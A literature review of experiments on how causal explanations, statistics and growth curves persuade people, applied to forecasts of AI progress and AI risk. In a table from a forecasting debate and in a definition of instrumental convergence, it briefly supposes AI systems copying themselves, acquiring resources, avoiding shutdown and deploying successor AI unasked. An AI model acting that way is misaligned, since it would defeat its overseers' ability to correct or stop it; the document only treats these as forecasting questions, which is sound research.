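Hoeken (2001), in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, gave 324 people an invented newspaper article in which the mayor of Doetinchem, a Dutch town, wanted to build a cultural center. Some council members feared that citizens would have to pay for the center's losses, but the mayor predicted a profit within four years. Each person read one of three 75-word arguments for this prediction.

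The anecdote was that a similar center in Groningen had made a profit within four years, although Groningen is a much larger university city in another region. The statistic came from a study of 27 centers in towns of various sizes, which on average had made a profit within four years. The causal version gave three reasons to expect visitors: people from nearby towns already traveled to a distant center, a popular movie theater in the area had burned down, and Doetinchem had a growing number of well-educated, well-off residents.

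Readers rated how likely the profit was and then how good the argument was, both on seven-point scales.

| Evidence | Acceptance of the prediction | Rated quality of the argument | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.66 |
| Statistic | 4.17 | 3.95 | 0.58 |
| Causes | 3.62 | 3.91 | 0.38 |

The statistic convinced people most, by about half a point. People thought the causal explanation was as good an argument as the statistic, but it convinced them no better than the anecdote about a very different city. These differences are modest, since the type of evidence explained only about 3% of the variation in acceptance. Vividness can't explain the differences, because readers found all three versions about equally vivid.

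Hoeken suggested two reasons why people might rate a causal argument highly without accepting its conclusion. They may not notice that the argument is sound until someone asks them to examine it. Or they may assume that causal arguments are convincing, as people do with colorful language, even when one hasn't changed their minds. If the first explanation is right, a forecaster could persuade people by going through the links in the research feedback loop one at a time, but under the second, they might praise the forecaster's reasoning and keep their old forecast.

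The experiment also had a flaw, because its two kinds of evidence came from different sources. An independent organization of municipalities supplied the statistic, but the mayor, who wanted the center built, supplied the causal explanation. Hoeken doubted that this mattered, because readers who distrusted the mayor should also have rated the quality of his argument low. But a reader can think the mayor's reasons are good and still suspect that he has left out the reasons against building it.

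In contrast, Slusher and Anderson (1996) found that a causal explanation changed more beliefs than a statistic did when they tried to correct the idea that AIDS spreads through casual contact. The statistical message described a study of more than 100 people who had lived with someone without knowing that person had AIDS. They had hugged, kissed and eaten together, and nobody had caught the disease. The causal message explained that the virus is not concentrated in saliva, is not present in sweat, and has to enter the bloodstream in a high concentration to infect someone.

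Tobin and Weary (2008), in *The Effects of Causal Uncertainty, Causal Importance, and Initial Attitude*, report that people who read a causal explanation changed their beliefs more than people who read only a statistic, whether or not the explanation came with the statistic. Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, report that people whose existing beliefs conflicted with the message discounted the statistic but not the explanation.

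### When an explanation works better

One difference between the experiments is what readers believed beforehand. Few people probably had a view about the finances of a cultural center in Doetinchem, but many of Slusher and Anderson's readers already had a theory of how AIDS spreads. A statistic contradicts such a theory without replacing it, so a reader can keep the theory and assume that something is wrong with the study. Slusher and Anderson argued that a belief lasts as long as people can think of more explanations for it than against it, and a causal message gives them new explanations against it.

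This would matter for AI because many people already have a theory of why machines can't do certain kinds of work. Someone who thinks research requires a human spark can dismiss a benchmark score as a trick. An account of what researchers do, and which parts AI systems already do, is harder to dismiss. Explanations can also be too persuasive. Tobin and Raymundo cite earlier research in which people who had explained why two things were related kept believing in the relationship after learning that the original evidence was false.

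The causal arguments in the two experiments also had to prove different things. One missing necessary condition is enough to show that AIDS doesn't spread through sweat, and sweat does not contain the virus. But showing that a center will make a profit means showing that everything needed for a profit will be in place. The mayor's reasons were all about demand, and a center with plenty of visitors can still lose money if it costs too much to run. Readers could therefore accept every reason he gave and still doubt his prediction.

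The forecast that AI will rapidly speed up its own development has the same difficulty as the mayor's prediction, because every step in the loop has to be strong enough. The objection that a fixed supply of chips would stall the loop is more like the message about AIDS, because one missing condition would be enough to prevent the outcome. Mechanism arguments may therefore be more persuasive when they rule an outcome out than when they predict one. Neither experiment tested this directly, and comparing the two gives only weak evidence because they also differed in topic, source and readers.

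*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* provides some evidence that a complete explanation matters. In its first experiment, people saw tables showing how often two things occurred together and gave higher ratings to an explanation that included a full mechanism. A companion experiment suggested that merely pointing to a mechanism may not be enough. People rated explanations rather than forecasts, but the results fit the idea that "AI will improve itself" persuades less than an account of how it would do so.

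How a speaker is described may also matter. In another experiment by Tobin and Raymundo, students read arguments against a longer spring break by an expert on student well-being. All the arguments gave causes, but some predicted serious harm, such as lower grades, and others trivial harm, such as checking e-mail less often. When the introduction described the expert as good at identifying causes, the arguments predicting serious harm persuaded students more than those predicting trivial harm. They were not more persuasive when it described him as good at predicting effects but poor at identifying causes.

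Readers also differ in how much the quality of a causal argument affects them. Tobin and Weary gave 299 people arguments against legalizing casinos in Ohio, supported by either causes or statistics, and reported no overall difference between the two. Among supporters of gambling, the quality of the causal arguments mattered only to those who both doubted their understanding of why things happen and cared about understanding it. A second experiment, with 83 supporters of gambling, varied only the explanations. Some people read the stronger explanation, that gamblers who run out of money go into debt and start to steal. Others read the weaker one, that casinos make a town seem corrupt, which leads its residents into drugs and theft. The stronger explanation was more persuasive mainly to readers with both traits. A forecaster who repairs a weak link in an argument about AI may therefore persuade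 careful readers without affecting most of the audience.

Each of these comparisons used a single topic, so the choice of topic could have produced the result. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002) avoided this problem by having 160 rail passengers rate 20 claims. One claim was that relaxation rooms in offices sharply reduce sick leave. The statistical evidence for it was that companies with such rooms had 24% less sick leave, and the causal evidence was that an hour's rest each day lowers pressure and stress, which keeps employees healthier. Every passenger saw some claims with each kind of evidence and some with none.

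Statistics and causal explanations were about equally convincing, and both were more convincing than anecdotes. Statistics did slightly better than causal explanations, but the difference may well have been chance. A professor restating the claim was also about as convincing as either. This study covers 20 claims, so it is better evidence about arguments in general than either the Doetinchem or the AIDS experiment, and it doesn't clearly show that people find causal explanations less convincing than statistics.

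### Stories and mechanisms

Most research on evidence compares statistics with anecdotes rather than with causal explanations. *Anecdata*, an article on how children and adults weigh the two, summarizes the reviews. Baesler and Burgoon (1994) counted 19 experiments. Anecdotes were more persuasive in 13, statistics were more persuasive in two, and four showed no difference. But many of the anecdotes were also longer, clearer or more vivid than the statistics. When Baesler and Burgoon held these features constant in their own experiment, statistics were more persuasive. Two later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also favored statistics. A third, by Zebregs and colleagues (2015), found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while anecdotes had more effect on what people intended to do. Because a forecast is a belief, statistics are probably better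 than anecdotes for changing forecasts.

We can learn little about mechanism arguments from these results, because an anecdote need not contain a mechanism. In the test with 20 claims, the anecdote about relaxation rooms described Thomas Kepers, an office worker who had not called in sick since he started using one. It gave no reason why the room should have helped, whereas the causal version gave a reason without mentioning an actual employee. A scenario such as *AI 2027* has characters and events as well as causes, so an experiment on anecdotes can't show which of these its readers respond to.

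People often supply a causal explanation when the evidence doesn't include one. In the experiment reported in *Anecdata*, 109 children and 65 undergraduates helped someone choose between two solutions to a problem, such as two medicines. A personal story supported one solution, and a bar graph showed that the other had worked for most people who tried it. Seven-year-olds chose the solution with the graph 42% of the time, ten-year-olds 60% and undergraduates 75%. Those who preferred the story often said that the solution had caused the good outcome, although one person's recovery can't show this.

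A study of how people judge their own health risks also compared frequencies with scenarios. Participants felt more susceptible to chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, after reading about its frequency. A scenario seemed to affect only those without an intimate relationship, and neither kind of information changed how susceptible participants felt to HIV. The frequencies had the broader effect, but judgments about personal infection risk are weak evidence of how people judge AI forecasts.

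### Guessing where a growth curve ends

Audiences also have trouble with trend arguments because people tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In an early study, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to forecast pollution from earlier figures, and the forecasts were far too low whether the figures appeared in a table or a graph. Later researchers found the same error in forecasts of retirement savings.

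Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, measured how large the error becomes at different growth rates. He asked 455 people to imagine that a bank gave them one dollar and added a fixed percentage every year. Each person was given one of six growth rates, saw the balance for the first three years, and then guessed, without calculating, what it would be after 20 and 40 years.

| Growth per year | Correct balance after 20 years | Share who guessed too low | Correct balance after 40 years | Share who guessed too low |
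|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8 × 10²¹ | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 99% | $1.3 × 10³¹ | 95% |

At 50% growth a year, every participant guessed too low for year 40. The median guess was about $135, and the correct answer was $11 million. A straight line through the first three years would give $33. Most people therefore expected some acceleration, but their guesses were far closer to the straight line than to the actual growth curve.

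METR's slowest estimate has time horizons growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 260%. That is close to the 250% condition, in which 71 of 72 people guessed too low. Forecasts from METR's chart usually cover two to five years instead of 20 or 40, so intuitive guesses about AI should miss by less, though they will probably still be too low.

Anyone with a calculator can avoid the mistake of treating exponential growth as linear. Meikle gives the example of the biochemists who set out in 1990 to read the whole human genome within 15 years. They had read only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year, and at that pace the work would have taken thousands of years. But they correctly expected computing speed to grow exponentially, and they finished in 13 years.

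Experts on exponential growth bias can also get the numbers wrong. In a 2024 University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle asks whether people would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The release gives the penny's final value as more than $184 billion, but it is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

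### Meikle's studies of AI

Meikle expected people to underestimate AI because of this bias, and also to resist conclusions they disliked, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. He tested both ideas on Americans he recruited online.

In September 2017 he asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or whether they already could. He judged that computers had already done four of them: beating people at matching images, identifying types of cancer, beating a professional at poker, and checking legal documents for errors. The median answer was 2030 for identifying cancer and 2020 for the other three. Between 5% and 15% said computers would never do them.

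Most participants' beliefs about what computers could do were therefore out of date, but this does not show that they misjudged a growth curve, because someone who had missed the news about poker would give the same answer. The cancer question was also ambiguous, because a person could know about a successful trial and still doubt that computers could do the job reliably in hospitals.

Meikle's next study contradicted his prediction. He asked 388 members of the public questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts. One survey had asked when there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The other had asked when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a human questioner tries to tell the computer's typed answers from a person's. The table shows the median year each group gave for each of three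 probabilities.

| Event | Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Public | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test | Public | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test | Experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

The public expected both events as early as the experts did, or earlier, even though other participants in the research were unaware of what AI could already do. The gap was widest for the 90% dates, which the public put 20 to 25 years earlier. The comparison is loose, because the experts had answered in earlier years and Meikle lacked the data for a statistical test.

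A forecast later than the experts' is not always a mistake, as self-driving cars show. In a pilot study, 100 people gave a median date of 2055 for when such cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, told Meikle that it would probably not happen until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. In 2025 self-driving cars drove far less than 90% of the miles.

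### Rejecting the result of one's own growth rate

The most relevant of Meikle's studies let people choose the trend themselves. He asked 802 people how much more or less intelligent computers were than humans (or, for half of them, chimpanzees), and how fast computers were improving each year. A program then calculated how the two would compare after 50 years. For example, someone might say that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year. Over 50 years, that rate would multiply computer intelligence by about 640 million, making computers roughly 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with the result on a seven-point scale.

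Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen one of the faster growth rates, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle concluded that people accept a growth rate but reject what follows from it when they dislike the result. He assumed that they would find it more unpleasant for computers to surpass humans than to surpass chimpanzees.

Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant leaned toward agreeing even with the result about humans, and "reject" is too strong a word. The groups differed by only a quarter of a point, or a little over half a point at the faster growth rates. Something other than dislike could also explain the difference. Some people may think that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have abilities no computer can match, and they would find the human version less likely however they felt about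 it.

The study's more useful finding is that average agreement with the calculated result was lukewarm in both groups, even though participants had chosen the starting point and growth rate themselves. Anyone who fully accepted those two assumptions should have agreed strongly. Some may reasonably have doubted that the growth would last for 50 years. Others may have thought that "a million times more intelligent" means little, or chosen their numbers carelessly. In each case, participants could agree that computers improve by 50% a year without accepting what that rate would produce.

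In another study, Meikle varied how pleasant the conclusion was. He asked 639 people how much they agreed with four statements about technology. One was that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks that people can do today. One group read the plain statements. A second group read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and a third read that it would cause mass unemployment. The other three statements also had plain, pleasant and unpleasant versions. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

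Both longer versions add a consequence, so both should seem less probable than the plain one, but only the unpleasant version lowered agreement. People may have committed the conjunction fallacy only when they welcomed the added detail. But they could also have had a better reason, such as thinking that new machines usually create new jobs. Meikle did not separate how much people disliked mass unemployment from how unlikely they thought it was.

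His last study varied both the growth rate and whether the result was pleasant. 909 people read that computers would help with, or replace people in, 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018, and that this number would then grow by 50,000 jobs, by 10% or by 50% each year. They rated their agreement with the claim that computers would help with or take over essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate. Agreement averaged 4.09 when the computers would bring prosperity and 3.48 when they would bring unemployment and poverty. It averaged 3.99 for the slowest growth, 3.76 for the middle rate and 3.63 for the fastest.

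Meikle expected people to resist bad news more strongly when growth was fast, but found no significant sign of this. The lower agreement for fast growth may be reasonable, because anything that happens by 2055 has also happened by 4516, so the later date should always seem at least as likely. More surprisingly, almost 2,500 extra years raised agreement by only about a third of a point. The question also contained an error. At 50% a year, 50,000 jobs would grow to 125 million by 2038, not by 2055 as Meikle stated.

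*Unaware and Unaccepting*, by Meikle and Bonner, later reported two experiments on the same subject. According to the University of Kansas, the experiments again found that people underestimate AI and reject the unpleasant implications of rapid progress, even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle told the university that people think AI won't surpass human intelligence because they don't want it to. His data support a weaker claim, since unwelcome conclusions were rated only 0.25 to 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale.

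### Which part of the discount is real

The Doetinchem experiment supports a narrow version of the claim that listeners discount causal pathways. A few separate causes, offered by someone with an interest in the outcome, can be less convincing than a record of similar cases. People may be right to prefer the record, because the record of 27 centers reflects everything that affected their profits, including costs and bad luck, while the mayor listed only the causes that helped his case. But causes did about as well as statistics across 20 claims, and better than a statistic in correcting a false belief about AIDS, so the experiments do not support a general discount.

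None of these experiments compared a mechanism with a growth curve. Their statistics were averages or counts of past cases, which forecasters would call reference classes. The experiments therefore resemble Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky over precedents more than a choice between METR's chart and the research feedback loop.

Meikle's studies suggest that someone who accepts talk of exponential growth might balk at a concrete pathway at least partly because its conclusion is specific and unwelcome, rather than because it relies on a mechanism. A listener can agree that "AI is improving exponentially" without accepting any date or outcome, and is probably imagining far too small a result. "AI agents will be designing their own successors by 2028" includes both a date and an outcome, and it implies that researchers may lose their jobs. In the studies, people gave only lukewarm support to the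 results of growth rates they had chosen themselves, even though those results involved no causal steps.

An experiment with three groups could test whether people discount mechanisms or resist the conclusion. The first group would read only that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every four months. The second would also read where that growth leads, such as AI finishing month-long research projects by a stated year. The third would read a causal account that leads to the same result in the same year. If people discount mechanisms, the third group should be less persuaded than the second. If they resist the conclusion, the second and third groups should give similar answers, and only the first should readily accept what it read.

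## What happened when people tried to change minds about AI

Since 2016, bloggers and researchers have tested whether essays, debates, talks and stories change what people believe about AI. None of the studies below made the three-group comparison of growth curves and causes. Most measured how likely or how worrying people think an AI catastrophe is. The two kinds of argument are hard to separate on that question, because no measured trend ends in human extinction. A growth curve can show AI systems becoming more capable, but anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to say what would cause it.

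### Essays and short arguments

In 2016 Scott Alexander, who later rewrote *AI 2027* for its authors, asked about 3,000 readers of his blog to each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Slate Star Codex). Four essays argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. The fifth, the control, asked whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10 afterward, and about half also did so beforehand.

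Concern rose by 0.5 points on average, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four essays on AI left readers more concerned than the control did, but the differences among the four were not significant.

Comparing two of these essays comes close to comparing trend and mechanism arguments. Tim Urban's essay on Wait But Why opens with a curve of accelerating human progress. Lyle Cantor argues from causes, using the example of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. But Urban also explains how AI could improve itself. Cantor's essay was also only about a fifth as long as the others, by his estimate, and readers complained about its academic style and its appeals to famous scientists. The essays' similar results therefore can't show that trend and mechanism arguments persuade equally well.

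The test could also have missed a real difference. Each essay had about 600 readers. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, the test would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points between two essays.

Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
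|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Alexander was surprised to find little evidence that each essay moved readers most on the question it addressed most directly. If readers had judged each step by the evidence for it, an essay that opens with a growth curve should have moved them most on the first question, and an essay about an AI's goals should have moved them most on the fourth. He suggested that readers who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. If so, they were responding more to the overall message than to the kind of evidence behind each part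 of it.

His readers were an unusual audience. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and most presumably liked his writing. One reader also pointed out that people could easily tell which essays were meant to persuade them and that they may have raised their ratings out of politeness.

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled the American public with much shorter texts. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

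The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control: people with harmful aims, tools that can cause a catastrophe, and events that move too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a new species or as capable agents with their own goals came next. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, and a commenter suggested that this figure lowered the estimates of people who had started higher. Trend arguments nearly always include numbers, so they could have the same effect on listeners who already expect more than the trend implies.

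These results would fit the idea that people more readily accept causes they have seen at work before. However, AI Impacts included a control argument that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. Only about 45 people saw each argument, and about 16 of them changed their answers, so the ranking could easily be noise. The ranking also mostly compares mechanisms with one another, because the arguments other than the appeal to experts describe ways things could go wrong.

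The polls are more useful as a warning that the method affects the results. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included options below 5%, than when they used a slider. They changed their answers more often with the slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

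### Eight weeks of debate

A much longer attempt took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

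The skeptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from organizations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. In a final survey, each group could list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed.

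Concerned participants gave the skeptics both trend and mechanism arguments. They pointed to the growth of computing power and the steady improvement of language models, and they argued that AI would speed up AI research and that systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. The skeptics distrusted long chains of reasoning, and three of them named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group. But one concerned participant's summary of the skeptics' case also included doubts about extending trend lines. Another listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying", which suggests that some skeptics wanted more detail, but a third wrote that the skeptics would not accept such a story as a basis for a probability.

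The debate also provides little evidence about whether people discount the research feedback loop. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterward, including whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and whether they could kill everyone.

### Demonstrations that would move the skeptics

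Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics who were unmoved by theory expected real events to change their views. The table gives median estimates for some events that could happen by 2030. For comparison, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was 0.10% when the project began.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to the concerned | Chance, according to skeptics | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens |
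|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second deadlier than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 1.30% |
| AI heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 0.3% | 1.00% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 1.00% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 0.21% |

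The first event would raise the typical skeptic's estimate tenfold. If it did not happen, some of the concerned would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for several more years without showing these abilities. Learning whether it happened would be expected to narrow the gap between the most representative pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Arithmetic partly explains why the expected change is small. Today's probability has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.10% therefore can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%. A skeptic at 0.10% who gives the first event a 1% chance, and would move to 1.00% if it happened, must expect to fall only to about 0.09% if it doesn't. The skeptics' low expectation of changing their minds therefore doesn't show that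 they were stubborn, though they may have been.

The last row describes a version of the feedback loop. Even a demonstration of it would only have doubled the skeptics' estimate. They had little reason to raise it further because they already expected very capable AI.

Faster economic growth would not have settled the argument either. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some reasoned that such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people could control powerful AI. The same growth data can therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on the mechanism a person has in mind.

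### Who has to supply the steps

The concerned group gave more weight to arguments with several steps, and Rosenberg and colleagues count this among the deeper differences in worldview between the groups. This difference may simply follow from what each group was predicting. A skeptic only has to point out that no technology has ever killed everyone, while someone who expects the future to break with this record has to explain why, which takes a chain of causes. If that is the reason, the concerned group need not have any special liking for long arguments.

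If the explanation is right, skeptics should turn to mechanisms when they themselves predict a break in a trend, and they did. They thought AI would probably be able to do nearly all mental work by 2100, yet their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. To explain this delay, skeptics argued that a few important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that developers might run out of useful training data. These are all causal arguments, and most had no more direct evidence than the arguments the skeptics rejected.

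The concerned group used past records when they helped its case. It cited the recent pace of AI progress and noted that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. One member also reversed the skeptics' multiplication argument, arguing that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on which record counts as the precedent. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent. Hanson and Yudkowsky were divided by the same reference class problem, and a rule about who must argue first can't solve it.

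The explanation also doesn't make a long argument more reliable. If careful people study such an argument for weeks and remain unconvinced, that is some evidence against it. The evidence is weaker here because the institute chose the skeptics for their low estimates, and because superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within two years. But selection can't fully explain why the skeptics remained unconvinced. In the larger 2022 tournament from which the institute recruited them, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

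The same reasoning could also explain why listeners might accept exponential growth but balk at a causal pathway. "AI will keep improving exponentially" sounds like a continuation of the past, while "AI agents will take over the laboratory" sounds like a break from it, even if the first claim implies the second. A listener who applied the rule consistently would also ask for causes from anyone who predicts that the growth of time horizons will soon slow.

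### AI experts and a Harvard audience

The experts in the debate had already thought hard about AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, many of whom hadn't thought hard about it. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Those less familiar with such concepts tended to worry less, but this correlation can't show that learning the concepts causes worry.

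Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. In one passage, Stuart Russell summarized fears about AI systems with the wrong goals. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, used as the baseline, was an ordinary WIRED news article that did not mention extinction.

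Readers became slightly more concerned about AI, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects. Russell's passage received the best ratings. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only large differences.

The written comments are more informative. One expert objected that "they extrapolate naively from a graph" and added that trends can't predict the future. Another mocked counting orders of magnitude and compared it to earlier attempts to predict the arrival of human-level AI from the number of transistors on a chip. A third saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". At least some experts, then, reject growth curves as firmly as others reject stories. Field published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell from them which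 objection is more common. The passages differed in author, age and tone as well as argument, and Aschenbrenner's essay combines extrapolated curves with a vivid story.

Estimates moved more at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

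Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies faced little outside interference. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Respondents who already knew the subject well changed least.

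| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. In Alexander's test, readers who knew little about the subject also moved somewhat more than average (0.8 points against 0.5), though that difference may have been due to chance. The figure for experts reflects only two people who changed their answers.

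The average rose despite Kestin's objections, whereas the printed counterarguments in AI Impacts' first poll seem to have lowered estimates. This may be because Soares could reply to each objection, but the audiences were also very different. People who attend a talk with that title are not typical, and about half of the roughly 180 who came are missing from the matched results. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard someone argue for them. Kestin and Soares can show that the average rose after the event, but not which of the arguments raised it.

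### Changing only the date

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a more tightly controlled experiment on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each group was given a different date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group was given none.

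According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates did not generally increase concern about job losses. The 2026 group should have worried most if nearness makes a threat feel more real. Earlier dates also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but did not change which policies they supported.

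Only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found this date more believable than an imminent one. The evidence for this is thin, because one text's effect can be significant and another's nonsignificant even when the two effects don't differ significantly from each other.

They changed little except the date, which avoided most of the problems of the earlier studies. But they did not compare kinds of support, since every text relied on the word of experts. Their result matters here because causal accounts of AI progress often come with early dates, and listeners who reject such an account may doubt the date more than the mechanism.

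### Stories about the reader's own life

The most detailed evidence on concrete stories comes from outside AI forecasting. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. AI agents then write an opening, work out how that future would affect the participant, and suggest how to continue each sentence.

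One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. In the story, the cuts had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, some people read a story by an expert instead, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

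The table shows how much more effective the personal stories were than each alternative. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Topic and outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
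| Satellite attack: how close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack: support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both topics came to feel closer by about the same amount, but views on policy changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people already had firm views about satellite security. Neither outcome is a forecast, since a person can feel that a risk is close, or want the government to guard against it, without thinking it any more likely.

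Specific detail made the stories both more vivid and easier to dispute. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both participants' praise and their complaints. Some thought no one with a serious illness would wait that long. Others accepted the wait but doubted that cuts to science funding would cause it, which is an objection to the mechanism. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were that the events were implausible, yet that experiment changed views on policy more. Christiano is therefore right to worry that readers will find an obvious mistake in any concrete story, but a story that some readers dispute can still persuade on average.

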